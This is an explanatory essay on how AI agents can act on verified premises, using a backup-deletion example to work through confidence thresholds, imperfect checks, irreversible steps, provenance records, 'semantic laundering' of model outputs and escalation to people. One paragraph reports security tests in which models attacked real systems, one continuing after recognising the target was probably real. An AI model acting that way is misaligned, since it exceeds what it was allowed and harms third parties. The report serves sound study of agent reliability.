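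The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. On false statements, they were right 25.1 per cent of the time when their reasoning mainly checked whether *X* was true, and 75.8 per cent of the time otherwise. Nguyen and Salim then tested the explanation directly by telling the models whether to check the facts. With "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", average accuracy on false statements was 48.3 per cent without any such instruction. It rose to 80.7 per cent with an instruction not to check, and fell to 37.2 per cent with an instruction to check.

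So these models can mostly keep the two questions apart when the prompt makes clear which one to answer. An instruction not to check facts could raise the score on this task just by making models say "yes" more often, but Nguyen and Salim have some evidence against that explanation. When they reduced one model's attention to *X* while it answered, its accuracy on users' false beliefs rose from 59 to 71 per cent, while its accuracy at judging whether false statements were true fell only from 83 to 80 per cent. The same change did little for the other nine models. Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed frontier models or conversations longer than a single exchange.

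## How an AI agent can act on verified facts

Even a model that never confuses knowledge with belief can't directly follow the rule "take *p* as given if you know *p*". Whether it knows *p* depends partly on whether *p* is true, and it can judge that only from evidence such as the text it is working from, the results of any checks it has run, and perhaps some measure of its confidence. A developer therefore has to replace "if you know *p*" with a condition the agent can test, such as "if the status report lists the backup as complete". An agent can apply such a condition correctly and still reason from something false, for example if the report is wrong.

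### What a check can establish

A check supports *p* only if it is more likely to pass when *p* is true than when *p* is false. Take the agent from the deletion case, with its credence of 0.999 that the backup is complete. Suppose it runs a check that passes every complete backup, and let *m* be the fraction of incomplete backups that pass as well. If this backup passes, the agent's credence should become

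credence ÷ (credence + (1 − credence) × *m*)

If *m* is 0.1, that is 0.999 ÷ 0.9991, or about 0.9999. The doubt shrinks from one in a thousand to about one in ten thousand.

A claim that has passed a check can still be false. For example, if an agent checks a dataset's backup by comparing only file names, a corrupt file with the right name will pass. The claim can also be out of date if somebody has added files to the dataset since the check. And the agent can misread the result. A log entry that the backup job has finished doesn't mean that the backup is complete, since the job may have skipped files. A more thorough check would find the corrupt file, but it wouldn't stop people from changing the dataset or the agent from misunderstanding the log.

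Other premises come from an agent's instructions, and the agent may never check them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that prompts in some of the company's security tests wrongly told its models that they had no internet access. The models treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise, and one continued its attack even after recognising that its target was probably real.

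### Acting above a threshold

The simplest rule an agent could follow is to take *p* as given whenever its credence in *p* is above a fixed number, such as 0.99. Kyburg quotes the computer scientist Peter Cheeseman, who in 1985 called something like this "a reasonable compromise". Kyburg objects that small doubts add up when an agent combines many premises. But the rule can also fail with one premise, because it ignores how bad a mistake would be. An agent with a credence of 0.995 would delete the dataset even if a mistake meant a loss of 1,000, so its expected loss would be about 4. With a credence of 0.98, it would leave the dataset alone even if a mistake meant a loss of only 1, and give up an expected gain of 0.96.

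A better rule sets the threshold by the stakes, as Kyburg does. If the only alternative is to do nothing, and acting gains *g* when *p* is true and loses *L* when *p* is false, the agent should act when

credence > *L* ÷ (*L* + *g*)

With a gain of 1, the threshold is about 0.909 for a loss of 10 and about 0.999001 for a loss of 1,000. The agent's credence of 0.999 is well above the first threshold and just below the second.

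This rule fails when the agent has a better alternative than doing nothing. If the possible loss is 500, the threshold is about 0.998, so the agent can delete at once under the rule, with an expected value of 0.499. But a perfect check beforehand would raise the expected value to 0.949, even after subtracting 0.05 for the check itself. For the formula to give the right answer, the agent has to measure *g* and *L* relative to its best alternative, which here is to check first.

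The rule also requires very fine distinctions between high credences. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) asked models to choose among ten descriptions of their confidence, from "no chance" to "almost certain", the highest of which covers 0.9 to 1. That scale may be adequate for multiple-choice questions, but it puts the thresholds for a loss of 10 and a loss of 1,000 in the same band.

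Past records may be a better source of such numbers than a model's own confidence. If 3 of the last 3,000 backups with the same status report turned out to be incomplete, that supports a credence of about 0.999, regardless of the model's confidence. This estimate depends on the past backups being comparable to the current one, though, and a new version of the backup software could make the old records irrelevant.

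### Stating the threshold in the question

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and co-authors, 2025) proposes the same kind of threshold for testing language models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is only 5 per cent sure of an answer does better by guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper reviewed graded answers only as right or wrong.

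Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question. The instructions ask the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, since a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. If the model's confidence is *c*, its expected score from answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

which is above 0 exactly when *c* is above *t*. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for a target of 0.75, and 9 for a target of 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the target of 0.75, which is a slip.) This is the stakes rule again, with a gain of 1 and the penalty as the loss. A target of 0.999 would need a penalty of 999, close to the loss of 1,000 in the deletion case.

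*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to stated penalties. It put 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of 2025, with default settings. The table shows average scores when a wrong answer lost 1 point. For the last column, each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed.

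| | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, two answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Every model did better when the question stated the penalty, and the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But they didn't abstain nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero when they answered only once, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

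Comparing two answers is a crude check, but it helped every model in the table. It also lowered their ordinary accuracy. When the question didn't state how abstaining would be scored, the check reduced Gemini 3 Pro's share of right answers from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer who chose between systems by accuracy alone would therefore leave the check out.

These results are about declining to answer, so they don't show whether an agent would run more checks when more is at stake. An agent can decline without effort, but a check takes time and may interrupt its task. The agent also often has to judge the stakes for itself because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, users rarely specify a confidence threshold.

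### Whether models act on their stated confidence

Setting any threshold on stated confidence assumes that a model's stated confidence is related to what it does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with four medical tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, and each case was repeated five times. A model first estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, it saw the same case and could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

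If a model's stated probability that a patient is ill reflects all the relevant information the model uses, its decision to diagnose shouldn't tell us anything more about whether the patient is ill. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model gives each of 100 patients a probability of 0.3, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses 20 of the 100, and 15 of those 20 are ill, compared with 15 of the other 80. All 100 patients had the same stated probability, so the model must have based its decisions partly on information that the probability left out.

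All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To measure how serious the failures were, Yamin and colleagues predicted who was ill from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by 15 per cent on average for Llama 4 Scout, a fairly small model. The reduction was only 5 or 6 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with either high or minimal reasoning, and for two of these three the data are also compatible with no reduction.

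The models' choices usually changed with their stated probabilities. In 9 of the 16 combinations, a higher probability clearly shifted the choices towards those that make more sense if the patient is ill. Six others were consistent with this pattern, and only Llama on the fever cases clearly went against it. So a stronger model's stated probability is an incomplete but useful guide to what it will do.

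The tests work without any assumption about how a model values the outcomes, so they can't show whether it acts at a sensible threshold. A model that diagnosed a disease whenever the probability was above 0.2 could pass, even if a wrong diagnosis was disastrous. Smolin and Wilder examined this more directly by comparing the probability at which models switched actions with the threshold in the models' instructions. The strongest model came closest to following the instructions. Weaker models switched at different probabilities depending on how the prompt framed the same threshold. Such a model might decide differently when told "act only above 0.9" than when told "a mistake is nine times as bad as a success is good", although the two are equivalent.

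The wording of a prompt can also change a model's reported confidence. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tested whether confidence predicted that a model would follow misleading text in its prompt. On the less certain questions, models were more likely to follow the text when their confidence was low, which is reasonable, since an unsure agent has more reason to rely on other sources. But when the prompt asked about the model's own knowledge, Claude often followed the misleading text with high confidence. Its ratings varied a lot, but with the instructions rather than with what it knew.

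A developer can avoid some of these problems by having the model report a probability and having ordinary code compare it with the threshold. The code will apply the same threshold regardless of the prompt's wording. But it can't use information that the model left out of its probability, and it can't correct a wrong probability.

### Checks that miss errors

The rule for when to check assumed a perfect check. Suppose instead that the check misses a fraction *m* of errors. If the agent checks first and deletes only after a pass, it still risks the loss in those missed cases, so the check removes only (1 − *m*) of the expected loss. Checking is then better than deleting at once when

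(1 − credence) × (1 − *m*) × *L* > cost of the check

With the credence of 0.999, the gain of 1 and the cost of 0.05 from the deletion case, the best policy for each miss rate is:

| Fraction of errors missed | Delete at once for losses up to | Check first for losses up to | Leave the dataset alone above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | any size | never |
| 0.1 | 56 | 9,490 | 9,490 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1,898 | 1,898 |
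| 0.9 | 500 | 1,054 | 1,054 |
| 1 | 999 | never worth checking | 999 |

The last column matters because an imperfect check can be much better than no check and still not make it safe to act. With a miss rate of 0.1, checking and then deleting has an expected value of 0.949 − 0.0001 × *L*, which is negative for losses above 9,490. If the loss is a million, the agent shouldn't delete even after a pass, so the check can't change what it does and only wastes 0.05. An agent using the formula alone would still run the check.

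Some checks also reject complete backups. If this one rejected 1 per cent of them, the agent would miss about 0.01 in gains, which we would have to add to the other losses from checking.

A second check is useful only if it can find errors that the first one missed. Comparing file names twice won't reveal a corrupt file. After the first check, the remaining chance of error is only about one in ten thousand. Even if a second check independently catches 90 per cent of the remaining errors, at a cost of 0.05 it is worth running only when an error would cause a loss above about 555.

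Checks also limit how fast doubt accumulates over a long task. If an agent relies on 100 independent premises, each with a 0.99 probability of being true, the probability that all are true is about 0.37. It rises to about 0.90 if each premise passes a check that misses a tenth of errors. This calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, and it leaves out mistakes the agent makes when reasoning from the premises. A mistake early in the task can become a premise for everything that follows.

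### Irreversible steps

An agent that can't estimate its credence or the miss rate could follow a simpler rule: before any step it can't undo, check every premise the step depends on. The rule resembles the habit of suspending a default whenever a serious loss comes to mind, except that its trigger is a visible feature of the action, so the agent doesn't have to think of the loss.

The rule wastes effort on trivial irreversible steps, such as deleting a temporary file. It can also miss serious harm from steps that look reversible. If an agent publishes a document by mistake and then removes it, people who have read it will still know what it said.

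Often the agent can make the step reversible instead. Suppose it moves the dataset to a recycling bin for 30 days, and restoring it would cost 5. The possible loss falls from 1,000 to 5 and the expected loss falls to 0.005, so a check that costs 0.05 is no longer worth making. The agent now also relies on the premise that nobody will empty the bin early and that someone will notice within 30 days if the backup is incomplete.

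### Recording the source of a premise

An agent that works for hours or days may use a fact long after it checked it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, include systems for tracking provenance, meaning where information came from, in their requirements for trustworthy AI agents. A single agent could do this by storing each premise with its source and the conditions under which it expires. Its record in the deletion case might look like this:

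| Premise | Source | Time | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup is complete | Comparison of all file contents | 09:00 | When anyone changes the dataset or the backup |
| The owner permits the deletion | Message from the owner | 08:40 | At the end of this task |
| Nobody uses the dataset any more | Another model's summary of the team's notes | 08:55 | Before any irreversible step |

If a premise turns out to be false, the agent can also use the record to find and withdraw the conclusions it drew from that premise. Without the record, it might correct the premise but leave those conclusions in place.

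A fixed expiry time can be too early or too late, because the right time depends on the stakes. Suppose a perfect check has just confirmed the backup, and each hour afterwards there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that something damages it. After *n* hours the doubt is about *n* ÷ 10,000. By the rule for checking, a new check that costs 0.05 is worth making after about 10 hours if the possible loss is 50, but after only half an hour if the loss is 1,000. The same check can therefore be recent enough for one decision but too old for another, so it is better to store the time of the check than a single expiry time.

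A record can also preserve a misreading. If the agent stores "the backup is complete" when the check only counted files, it will later find that claim recorded as verified, although nobody verified it. Storing the result itself is safer. The agent can record "the dataset and the backup both contain 4,000 files" and work out what follows from that when making a decision.

### Semantic laundering

The third premise in the table came from another model. An agent can easily mistake such a claim for an observation because it may receive the claim through a tool, a program it calls to get information or do something. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) use the term "semantic laundering" for what happens when a weakly supported claim passes through a trusted interface and acquires the status of an observation without gaining any support.

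In their example, an agent consults a tool called "risk expert" about a task. The tool passes the question to another language model, which answers "high risk". The software adds this answer to the agent's text in the same way that it would add a thermometer reading, and the agent then bases its recommendation on it. Their argument that this leads to circular justification runs roughly as follows:

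1. The system treats the output of any tool as an observation.
2. Some tools return only what a language model has written.
3. So the system treats that model's claims as observations and can use them to raise the status of the agent's own claims.
4. Both sets of claims come from the same kind of process, so that process is being used to justify its own output.

Romanchuk and Bondar call the result a theorem and conclude that better models wouldn't solve the problem. They describe their work as an analysis of architecture, and it includes no experiments. They recommend labelling each tool by what it does. *Observers*, such as sensors and database queries, report the state of the world. *Computations*, such as sorting, transform existing observations. *Generators*, such as language models, produce new claims, which the system should never count as observations.

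Romanchuk and Bondar are right that passing through a tool doesn't by itself make a claim more likely to be true. If a model writes "the backup is complete", the sentence is no better supported when a tool returns it than when the agent reads it directly. But a tool can provide evidence by identifying the source of a claim. If a tool can return only the result of comparing the files, the agent learns a lot from knowing that a report came through it. Romanchuk and Bondar can accept this, since they agree that database queries and sensors provide real observations.

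Labelling tools isn't enough to prevent laundering, though. Suppose one agent guesses that the backup is complete and writes this in a status database, and another agent looks it up the next day. The query is an observer and works perfectly, but it shows only that the database contains those words. To catch this, the system would also have to label each entry with its original source.

Their rule for generators also seems too strict. Suppose an agent is 0.9 confident that a configuration is safe, and asks a second model that approves 95 per cent of safe configurations and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. If the second model approves, the agent's credence should rise to

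(0.9 × 0.95) ÷ (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.977

A second language model's approval can support the agent's judgment that an action is safe, even though the approval is also a model's output. The strength of that support depends mainly on how many of the agent's errors the second model catches, which developers can measure. If the second model shares all of the agent's blind spots and approves everything the agent considers safe, its approval leaves the agent's credence at 0.9. Claims of the same kind can support each other in other settings, as when two witnesses independently give the same account.

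Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that the support comes from the second model's record, which consists of observations. That seems correct, but then a better model with a better record would help, contrary to their conclusion, as long as the system treats the model's answers as fallible evidence.

Laundering has also been described as a version of Gettier's problem. The comparison works when the laundered claim happens to be true. An agent that deletes the dataset based on another model's lucky guess is then much like Smith in Gettier's ten-coins example. But laundering can just as easily lead an agent to treat a false claim as an observation, which is more dangerous.

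### Handing the decision to a person

An agent can also ask a person to decide. On the facts, a person is another imperfect check, so the same rule applies, with *m* as the fraction of errors she would miss and her time and the delay counted against asking. If her time is worth more than the deletion would gain, the agent should leave the dataset alone instead of asking. Unlike other checks, she may also know how bad the loss would be and may have the authority to accept the risk.

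How often a human reviewer misses an agent's mistake depends heavily on what the agent sends her. If the request reads "The backup is complete. May I delete the old dataset?", she can't spot a mistake in the first sentence without investigating for herself. She is much more likely to spot it if the agent tells her what the check compared, when it ran and what it could have missed. An agent that asks about everything makes each answer less useful, because a person who gets hundreds of these requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them closely.

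If an agent tells a person that a backup is complete and asks whether it can delete the original dataset, a yes gives it permission to delete. The yes isn't new evidence that the backup is complete unless she checked this herself. If she only approved the deletion and the agent records "a person confirmed the backup", it is attributing its own claim to her.
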